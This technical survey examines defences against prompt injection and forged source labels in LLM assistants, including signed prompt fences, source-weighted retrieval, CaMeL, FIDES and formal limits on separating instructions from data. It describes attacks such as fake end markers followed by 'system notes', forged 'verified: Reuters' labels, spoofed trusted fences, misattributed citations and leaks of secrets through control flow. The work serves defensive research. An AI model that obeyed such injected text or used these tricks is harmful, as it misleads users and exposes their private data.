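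The percentage in the table depends on how much text is signed and how often copies keep their signatures. If Reuters signed every report but only one copy in 20 kept its signature, the share that arrived signed would still be 5%. Small publishers and private individuals would be the last to sign, so a strict rule would affect them most.

In email, a missing signature can be informative. Under a standard called DMARC, a domain's owner can publicly ask receivers to reject messages that give the domain as their sender but fail authentication. A bank that signs all its email can use this to make unsigned messages in its name suspicious. A news agency could similarly promise to sign every page on its own website, but a missing signature on a copy elsewhere would still be weak evidence of forgery, since an honest website may have lost the signature when it copied the text.

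## Getting a verified origin to the model

Ordinary software can check whether Reuters signed a page and get a definite answer. A language model can't reliably do that check itself, so the application has to tell it the result. It usually does this in words such as "verified: Reuters", but a page's author can write the same words. The application can put its own note in a source field or between random delimiters, but the model still has to keep track of which note came from the application and which came from the page.

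A model that confuses the two notes can undo most of the value of the check. Suppose that every genuine page passes the signature check and only 1 in 1,000 forgeries does, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Every forger also writes "verified: Reuters" in the page, and the model mistakes that line for the application's note 20% of the time. The model then accepts a forgery as verified with this probability:

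0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2

The likelihood ratio falls to about 5. If half of all pages are genuine, a page the model accepts is now genuine with probability 0.83, down from 0.999. Even an unbreakable signature would leave that probability at about 0.83, because nearly all the errors now come from the model.

### Signed fences in the prompt

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes that the application sign every segment of the prompt. It wraps each one in an XML tag, called a fence, that describes the segment. The interest-rate page would get a fence like this:

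| Part of the fence | Value for the page |
|---|---|
| Content | The page's text, including "Source: Reuters" |
| Type | "content", as opposed to "instructions" or "data" |
| Rating | "untrusted", as opposed to "partially-trusted" or "trusted" |
| Source | A name the application chooses, such as "web_search" |
| Timestamp | When the application made the fence |
| Signature | A value computed from everything above |

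The signature is:

signature = Sign(private key, H(content ‖ metadata))

H is the SHA-256 hash, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. A gateway, an ordinary program between the application and the model, recomputes each hash and checks the signature with the public key. If any fence fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt. Otherwise it passes the fences to the model as text, with or without the signatures, which the model never checks.

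The application, not Reuters, makes this signature. It proves that the application rated the text "untrusted" and that nobody has changed the text or the rating since. This is useful if the application stores pages for months in a database that other people can write to. If it passes a page straight to the model after fetching it, nobody has much chance to tamper with the page, and random delimiters would separate it just as well. To tell the model about a signature from Reuters, the application would have to check that signature separately and put the result in the fence.

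Peh tested fences on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to rate restaurants from 1 to 5 based on written reviews. Half of the reviews contained a false end marker, followed by a "system note" with an instruction to output 100. Without fences, the attack succeeded in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini. With fences, it failed in all 300 attempts.

The signatures can't explain this result, because the attacks didn't tamper with a fence and the gateway had nothing to reject. The fenced prompts also came with security rules, including one to ignore any "system notes" in untrusted text, which was the form the attack took. Unsigned tags with the same rules might have worked as well, but Peh didn't test them.

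Neither model was trained with fences, and Peh expects reliable enforcement to require such training. The attacks were also static. Adaptive attacks nearly always defeated spotlighting, which, like fences, depends on marks and instructions. Peh lists injection through retrieved documents among the attacks the experiments did not cover. A stranger's text usually reaches a search assistant through such documents.

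Only one other test involved the signature. In that test, a review included text that closed its own fence and opened another, rated "trusted", with an invented signature. The gateway rejected the prompt before any model received it. Because the gateway rejects the whole prompt, anyone who puts a fake fence in a web page could stop the assistant from answering whenever its search returns that page. Peh's threat model excludes such denial-of-service attacks. An application could avoid the problem by replacing the angle brackets in incoming pages with harmless codes, which would also prevent the forgery without any cryptography.

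Training could make models respect such boundaries more reliably, but the trained delimiters in *LTBD* only separate trusted instructions from untrusted data and have no field for a publisher's name.

### Signed prompts and hash-chained context

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, don't rely on the model to respect a signature. In their system, ordinary code checks signatures when the model tries to use a tool. Each prompt is a signed record:

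P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The signature σ covers the other fields. When an agent turns "analyse quarterly sales data" into a narrower task, such as searching one report for revenue, the new record includes its parent's signature and the user's original request. The policy states which resources the prompt may use, and each new prompt can use only those that its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow. If the parent allows sales and customer files, and the tool and the organisation both allow sales and payroll files, the new prompt can open only sales files. An injected command might cause the model to request payroll files, but the code would block the request.

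An agent also keeps a history of earlier messages and results, called its context. Rajagopalan and Rao protect it with a hash chain:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ signature on the request ‖ result)

Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so if an attacker later inserts "User has admin role" into the stored history, the hashes no longer match. The chain doesn't show whether a result was true when it arrived, or who wrote it. If an authorised search returns the forged interest-rate page, the page becomes a valid link in the chain.

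Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives. They don't give the number of attacks or legitimate requests, and they put off the full details to a later appendix. Their examples also raise doubts:

- To catch a request for credentials reworded as one for "auth files", the system has a model score how far the request has drifted from the user's. The paper describes this layer as advisory in one place and its guarantee as cryptographic in another.
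- In another example, a rule against file names containing "credential" supposedly blocks a file called "cred.txt". Under the usual matching rules, it wouldn't.

They acknowledge that the system can't ensure a policy is complete or correct. They also have a commercial interest, since Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security and the system extends that company's platform.

Software that signs text automatically could sign the wrong text. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) sorts material into seven classes and provides no function for signing two of them, the model's own prose and untrusted tool output. If a model writes "I checked this with Reuters," the normal interface therefore has no way to sign that sentence.

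A signature also does nothing if no program checks it. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) tested models that answer questions from signed packages of professional work, using their own company's format. With the package, a model succeeded on 96% of 400 questions, compared with 86% when it had the same instructions and could search the raw files. But the study didn't test whether the software would reject a package with an untrusted signature, so the improvement is evidence that the packages' contents help, not that signing them does.

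### Choosing sources before the model reads them

An application can also drop a page because of its origin, so the model never receives the text and can't misread the label. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes lists of allowed or blocked domains that developers can set for web searches. If only reuters.com is allowed, the forged page on the unrelated domain never reaches the model, whatever is written at the top. Allowing a domain also allows its subdomains, so a developer who allows a blogging platform may admit thousands of unrelated authors. According to documentation from Posit, a software company, OpenAI's search tool also accepts allowed domains and Google's accepts blocked ones.

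A gentler method is to rank documents by source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × λ

They set λ by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government sources to 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.67, and an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.26.

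The researchers tested this with ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained deliberately false claims. Precision at five, the share of the top five results that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of false documents in the top five changed much less, falling from 0.32 to 0.28 (from 16 to 14 of the 50 places across all ten questions), and it rose on two questions.

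Even this small benefit depends on accurate metadata. If the AI-generated post were labeled "peer-reviewed", its score would be 0.81 and it would rank above the real article. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that such a label would bypass the penalty entirely. The weights are useful only if the application assigns labels based on evidence that the document's author can't control.

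Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, combine provenance with other signals and discard documents that score below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × agreement with other results + 0.20 × relevance

A document from a curated source has a provenance value of 1, so it scores at least 0.45 and is always kept. The same is true of any document with a forged label naming a curated source. In the experiments, every planted document was correctly labeled "POISONED" and had a provenance value of 0.1. Such a document could still score up to 0.045 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.595, because planted documents tend to agree with one another and match the question closely.

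The full system, which also filtered suspicious text and took a vote among three models, reduced attack success from 79% to 1% on one set of questions. When the attackers changed the documents' format to get past the filter, 62% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56% without a defence. Mohanty and colleagues call their labelling assumption unrealistic, because an application that could already identify planted documents would have solved the problem. Few researchers have worked on that problem directly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting the document collection or tracing failures back to it.

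### Curated collections and the open web

A service can avoid strangers' documents by searching only a collection that its own editors have approved. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues compared this with open web search in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026). They studied an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum on resuming membership talks. Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

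| Reviewed answers | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among those that answered | 87% | 72% |

The figures for flagged sources aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, which explains many of the gaps in coverage. When they didn't cover a question, the model usually said so, which may be better for a public service than giving an answer from a partisan blog.

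The web version's prompt included a list of trusted domains. In the researchers' test, including the list raised the share of the model's citations that were to those domains from 12% to 21%. An enforced domain filter would have raised that share to 100%, but the model would then have had no sources for questions the listed sites didn't cover.

Tiered retrieval is a compromise between the two. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes EZCollegeApp, which searches official college websites first, then a curated set of common questions, and then community posts. It moves to the next tier only if the previous one has no good match. A forged post could therefore affect an answer only when the first two tiers have no good match, but users may be least able to spot errors on those questions.

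### The Reuters page from fetch to answer

Suppose an assistant searches the open web for the bank's decision and finds the page on the unrelated domain. A careful application would handle it in five steps, with different people able to interfere at each one:

1. The application fetches the page over an encrypted connection, records the address and keeps an exact copy. The domain's owner can put anything on the page, as can anyone who breaks into the server. If another company runs the fetching tool, that company could also alter the page or the recorded address.
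2. It looks for a signature on the complete page and compares the signer with its list of publishers. Here it finds none. The page's author can't create a valid Reuters signature, but a thief with Reuters' key could, and so could anyone able to add a key to the application's list.
3. It deals with the page's own "Source: Reuters" line. Deleting it removes the simplest forgery, but the author can write "a Reuters report confirmed" in the middle of a paragraph, where a program may miss it. Deletion also prevents the model from telling the user what the page claims. Quoting the line as a claim keeps that information. In Zhu's test, quoted claims of authority had no effect on two models, but those claims concerned permission to reveal a password, not authorship.
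4. It attaches its own label, outside the page's text: "Fetched from an unrelated domain. No valid Reuters signature. The page names Reuters as its source." This is clearer than "unverified", which could refer to the address, the author or the facts. The page's author can imitate the label inside the page but can't change the real one. An employee or intruder with access to the application's database could, unless the application signs its stored labels as Peh proposes.
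5. It sends the prompt to the model. The model's provider could alter the prompt, and so could any company that relays it.

Relay companies, often called gateways, also write the records that customers would use to check what happened. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, propose a sealed environment, separate from the gateway's administrators, for the part that handles messages. That part signs a record of the request's route and the complete response. Their prototype completed 30 live requests. Such a record can help show that the label reached the provider unchanged, but not that the model took it into account.

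The model's answer can also misrepresent where its information came from. When an application supplies search results in Anthropic's format, each citation carries the source and title that the application provided, so a citation of the forged page would show the unrelated domain. But the model still chooses which page to cite. *CiteShade* (2026) shows that an attacker who controls one retrieved document can make a model give a false answer and cite a different, trusted document for it. *ProvenAI* (2026) notes that such a mismatch is possible even when every document is authentic and the application really retrieved every cited page.

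If the search also returned a genuine Reuters report, the assistant could therefore repeat the forged page's figure and cite reuters.com. The application can test for this by removing one page at a time and asking again. If removing the forged page changes the figure but removing the Reuters report doesn't, the citation is wrong. In *CiteShade*'s measured cases, the planted document always had the most influence on the answer, and the cited document had none.

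## What can be proved inside the model and enforced outside it

Most methods so far let the model decide how much a text's origin matters, and experiments can only show how often it decides badly. Two papers from 2026 argue that nobody can guarantee that a model of the usual kind will decide well. Other researchers have moved the decision about actions into ordinary software, where they can prove that certain attacks always fail.

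### The least possible error

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from a guessing problem. Someone tosses a coin to choose trusted or untrusted text, runs it through a model and shows you one of the resulting representations, such as a token's embedding or hidden state. You have to say which kind of text it came from. Even with the best possible rule, you will be wrong with this probability:

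least error = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how different the two kinds of text look. For each representation z, take its probability P(z) in trusted text and its probability Q(z) in untrusted text. Then add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The distance is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if no representation occurs in both. Suppose there are only three:

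| Representation | Probability in trusted text | Probability in untrusted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The total variation distance is ½(0.98 + 0 + 0.98) = 0.98, so the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − 0.98) = 0.01, or 1%. If you see A or C, you know the answer. B occurs 2% of the time, and then you can only guess, which is wrong half the time.

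That 1% is the average of how often you trust a stranger's text and how often you reject trusted text. If you always treat B as untrusted, the first rate is 0% and the second is 2%. So an average error above zero doesn't prove that any attack succeeds.

Attackers can also choose text that resembles trusted text. Pant and colleagues cover this case by using the smallest distance an attacker can achieve. If that distance were 0.6, the lowest possible error would be 20%. They expect the distance to shrink as attackers gain resources, but don't prove it.

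### How much the proof assumes

The formula is a standard result in statistics. It rules out perfect recovery of a text's origin only if the two kinds of text share some representations, so the argument depends on whether they do.

Single-token embeddings from different sources clearly overlap, because "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a web page. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokeniser, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages.

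This result does not cover whole contexts. A model identifying the source of "the" can also use the rest of the sequence, including the role markers, and extra information cannot reduce the total variation distance. If the software handles reserved tokens correctly, a short program could read the markers and assign every token to its role without error. For the complete token sequence, the distance is then 1 and the minimum error is 0.

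Hidden states do reflect the context, but Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for them instead of proving it. They argue that completely separate states would stop the model from processing user input in the same space as instructions. But two hidden states could match in thousands of numbers and differ only in one that encodes the role. States with different roles would then never coincide, yet the model could still process them in much the same way.

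Pant and colleagues also ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B and compared the average hidden states using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It was 0.61 at the input, peaked at 0.91 in layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by the last layer. They interpret these values as substantial overlap throughout. However, the statistic can be near zero for two groups of states that are close together but never coincide, so a moderate value isn't evidence of overlap. The two groups of text also differed in wording, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of origin.

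The main theorem concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its decisions to refuse a request, call a tool or save something to memory are the same for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing. The proof has three steps:

1. Untrusted text influences these decisions, because the model attends to it.
2. Anyone can express the same meaning in endless ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding meaningless characters.
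3. Training covers only a finite number of these versions, and correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

This is a sound reason not to treat a good test score as a guarantee. It doesn't prove that every model must fail, although the paper's wording sometimes suggests that. A model that refused everything and never called a tool would have the property for every possible text. So would a model that obeyed every command it found in a web page, however the author phrased it. Having the property is therefore different from resisting prompt injection.

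The theorem also exempts designs that use separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, and designs that completely block attention from control decisions to untrusted text. It exempts source labels that a text's author can't write and that last through every layer, and Pant and colleagues give ASIDE as an early example. Being exempt doesn't make a design secure. Some attacks still succeeded against ASIDE, and the finite attention bias in Provenance-Aware Transformers reduces the influence of untrusted text without blocking it. The last exemption is for software outside the model that decides which tool calls to allow, which developers can add to a model they can't change.

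### Whether anyone can forge a learned boundary

Bhattarai and Vu make a related argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (February 2026). Their theorem covers systems that put trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream of tokens and rely on the model to tell them apart by their content. They state that for any such system, there is some text that has a nonzero probability of making the model treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction.

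If a stranger can produce exactly the same token sequence as the developer, the model provably has to respond to both in the same way, because the tokens are its only input. The likelihood ratio is 1, as in the "Source: Reuters" problem.

The theorem claims more than that, but Bhattarai and Vu only sketch a proof. They write that an attacker can include role markers or search for a string that crosses the boundary the model has learned. Including role markers doesn't work if the tokeniser handles tags correctly. Adaptive attacks succeed so often that a suitable string may well exist for every useful model, but the sketch doesn't prove that one must.

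A probability above zero is also a very weak condition. Language models normally give every possible next token some probability, however small, so any tool call could in principle follow any page. The theorem would still hold if the failure happened once in 10^30 attempts, so it can't be used to tell a model that fails that rarely from one that fails every day.

Bhattarai and Vu add that they aren't predicting that every system will be compromised, and that training can reduce attacks. They conclude that training alone can't provide a deterministic guarantee, meaning one that holds on every run. Dongol's proof that a worst-case model can undo any reversible mark supports this conclusion.

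One proposal is to treat the model as an untrusted adviser. The model suggests actions from a fixed list, and a small program outside it allows or refuses each one. The program uses labels that a trusted component attaches to each piece of text, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. An injection could still make the model suggest something unsafe, but the program would refuse any forbidden action.

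### Following an address through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this idea to assistants that use tools. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which a privileged model plans the task and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

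This protects the plan but not the data it uses. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the flaw with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks for the address, but an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

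To prevent this, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an ordinary software interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits these labels, which are called capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

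Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the email address of the bank's press office on the interest-rate page and send it a question. The page's author has put their own address there instead. The policy lets the assistant fetch any page but send email only to addresses from a trusted source.

| Step in the program | Result | Source label |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page | The page's text, including the false address | Unrelated domain |
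| Ask the quarantined model for the press office's address | The attacker's address | Unrelated domain, inherited from the page |
| Send the question to that address | The interpreter blocks the call or asks the user | |

The page completely misleads the quarantined model, but the label doesn't depend on that model's output. Even if the page's author added "this address has been verified", or got the model to repeat it, the label would stay the same. The model also can't pass on a command to send a different email, because it can only return an address.

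*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan before any model reads a screenshot, including loops and branches for what might appear. A quarantined vision model then answers questions about the screen. Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan, although a misleading answer could presumably affect which branch of the plan runs.

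### What CaMeL costs

Someone has to write and maintain the security policies. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation and also warns of user fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests start accepting them automatically. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

The checks also block legitimate work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL completed half as many of the banking tasks in the agent benchmark AgentDojo with its policy checks as without them.

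The design is also slow. For one request, a model may have to write a program, rewrite it after an error and call the quarantined model several times. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes running CaMeL on its full benchmark, which is several times larger than AgentDojo, as impractical.

### How FIDES labels data

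*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that works within the usual agent loop, where the model chooses its next action after each result. FIDES gives every message, tool result and argument one label for integrity and another for confidentiality.

In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted or untrusted. The symbol ⊔ stands for combining the labels of two pieces of data:

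trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. A more detailed label can list everyone who may have written the data. If Ann or Ben could have written one text, and Ben or Carla another, any of the three may have contributed to a combination of the two. Confidentiality labels list the people who are allowed to read the data, and only people allowed to read both texts may read the combination.

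Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the data it uses, are trusted.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Developers can combine these rules or relax them for particular tools. With an email tool, for example, they can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

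Once the model reads an untrusted email, any later decisions might depend on it, so the system labels those decisions untrusted and the first rule blocks every consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents.

Suppose the user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The planning model fetches the emails into a variable, has a quarantined model summarise them into a second variable, and sends the summary. The planning model never reads the emails, so its decision to send the message is still trusted.

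Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the data. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. The planning model reads the answer, and a policy can let it continue because the answer carries only one bit of information from the email. FIDES also allows the planning model to read the full email, but then restricts what it can do afterwards.

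### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without a defence. With variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded. With the checks, none did, and adding the checks alone to the basic agent also stopped every attack. FIDES mainly helps to recover some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block:

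| Tasks completed, without attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Policy checks only | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Some of these failures are unavoidable under the policy, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, such as paying a bill. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or read data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

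The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This was fairer than labelling only the planted sentence, because the label also covered every harmless email body. But this method guaranteed that no attack in the benchmark came from a field marked as trusted, and a company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of future attacks.

The measured loss in completed tasks also depends partly on what researchers compare. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that real agents without such checks often ask a person to approve each consequential action. If approvals are unlimited, adding checks can lose up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. But with OpenAI's o3-mini, FIDES completed 50% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24% for a basic agent that needed approval for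 every consequential action.

Kolluri and colleagues raised the figure to 59% with Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if a stranger has added an eleventh task, the same endorsement covers that too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their experiments that people would stop every harmful action, which is doubtful if user fatigue is common.

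### Leaks through decisions

Labels are good at following data that a program copies. It is harder to follow information that affects which step the program takes next.

Garby and colleagues give an example from CaMeL. A variable called "rich" starts as true, with a public label, and the program changes it to false unless the customer's balance is above a threshold. CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the program makes the change. When the balance is above the threshold, the program skips the change, so "rich" keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later step can send an email if "rich" is true, and CaMeL's check will allow it.

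They also found that CaMeL's retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker can't directly write a program that does this, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text, but these gaps show that labels alone don't prove the system is secure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language, since features such as exceptions make information harder to track.

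FIDES allows this kind of leak by design. It guarantees that secret data won't flow directly to someone who shouldn't have it, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would block almost every visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every value has a label and any exception to the label rules must be written explicitly in the program. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that secrets can't affect public results in any program in this language, including programs that a model writes at run time. The proof doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL with its checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Those two attacks are consistent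 with the theorem, which covers how information flows, not whether a policy forbids everything an attacker might want.

### An agent that never obeys strangers

A useful assistant sometimes has to reveal private information. If a user tells it to answer meeting requests with the times the user is free, a stranger who asks for a meeting will learn something about the user's calendar. A rule that no private information may affect an outgoing message would forbid this.

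Dongol defines security by comparison instead. A reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The monitor is a program that allows or denies each tool call. A leak is a pair of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart, because the agent's visible behaviour differs between them when the attacker sends the same text. An agent is relatively secure if:

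leaks of the real agent ⊆ leaks of the reference agent

Suppose an email says "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. The attacker learns the user's free times, but the reference agent would have given out the same information in response to a genuine meeting request. The assistant therefore counts as relatively secure here, even though it followed a stranger's instruction. If the email also asks for a password reset code and the assistant sends it, the assistant is no longer relatively secure, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

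Dongol then proved that a simple rule prevents injected leaks. In one example, an assistant looks up the user's account number, reads an email and writes a summary. The email tells it to fetch a web address containing the account number, which would deliver the number to whoever owns the site. If the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the assistant reads the email, the model can still try to make the call, but nothing happens. The theorem extends this to every plan, subject to these conditions:

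- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Agents that let the model choose every call as they go along are outside the theorem.
- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. It may return them only in a fresh session, when the model no longer has the text.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call. One that changes a stored value, which the plan later sends, can still cause a leak.
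- The model can't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's earlier answers.
- The attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refusals. The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of messages goes out between one untrusted read and the next.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.

Withdrawing the email tool after the assistant has read the email and then a secret isn't enough, because an injected message can go out first. Asking the user for permission may not help either. If the user approves a reply but the monitor records only that the assistant may send one message, an injected message can use up that approval before the real reply goes out, so the monitor should record approval of the exact message.

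The rule can prevent an assistant from doing useful work, which the theorem doesn't measure. For example, an assistant can't answer an email after reading it if the rule blocks its email tool. A monitor that denied every call would also pass Dongol's test, because the reference agent has the same monitor and would be equally useless. The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything.

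An agent with a serious leak can also satisfy relative security. Suppose an assistant lets strangers guess a four-digit PIN once and tells them whether they were right. For any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair of PINs. If an injection makes the agent reveal the whole PIN, no new pair is leaked and the agent still counts as secure, even though a single guess would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Dongol defines a stricter version that rules out this case, and the tool-withdrawal theorem also holds for that version.

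CaMeL and FIDES fit the same framework. Withdrawing tools after the model reads untrusted text applies the FIDES rule about trusted decisions to everything the model has read. In Dongol's simplified model of CaMeL, labels stopped private notes from reaching an attacker through a quarantined model's answer, but they also blocked the honest reply. A plan that sent 1 or 0 depending on that answer could still leak something about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol did not model it.

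### Protecting actions and protecting beliefs

None of these systems checks whether a page is true. If the user asks whether the bank has raised its rate, the assistant only has to read the forged page and answer. It calls no dangerous tool and reveals no secret, so it can comply with every policy and still give the user a false answer.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their email example. An instruction in one of the emails could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the planning model would send it without detecting the manipulation. Such an instruction could just as easily produce a false summary. A policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data, but the assistant could then never send a summary of an untrusted email.

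The researchers made the same choice when they counted successful attacks. AgentDojo recorded three against FIDES with policy checks, and the researchers removed all three after inspecting them. One of their reasons for such corrections was that an attack had changed the text of an answer without changing what the agent did or revealing a secret. This is a reasonable way to test control over actions, but a reader who relied on the altered text would still have been misled. Kolluri and colleagues also note that these checks don't catch a model's own mistakes, such as misunderstanding a task.

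The labels can still help the reader, because FIDES also labels the assistant's final answer, and an application could use that label to show that the answer depends on untrusted text. The label does not depend on whether that text is true.

A false belief can also lead to a harmful action. Suppose the user tells the assistant to sell some bonds if the bank has raised its rate. The quarantined model reads the forged page and answers yes. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers, because they are too short to contain an instruction, would allow the sale. The assistant would be following only the user's instruction. A stricter policy would block the sale, but it would also block a sale based on a genuine Reuters report, unless the application had grounds to label that report as trusted.
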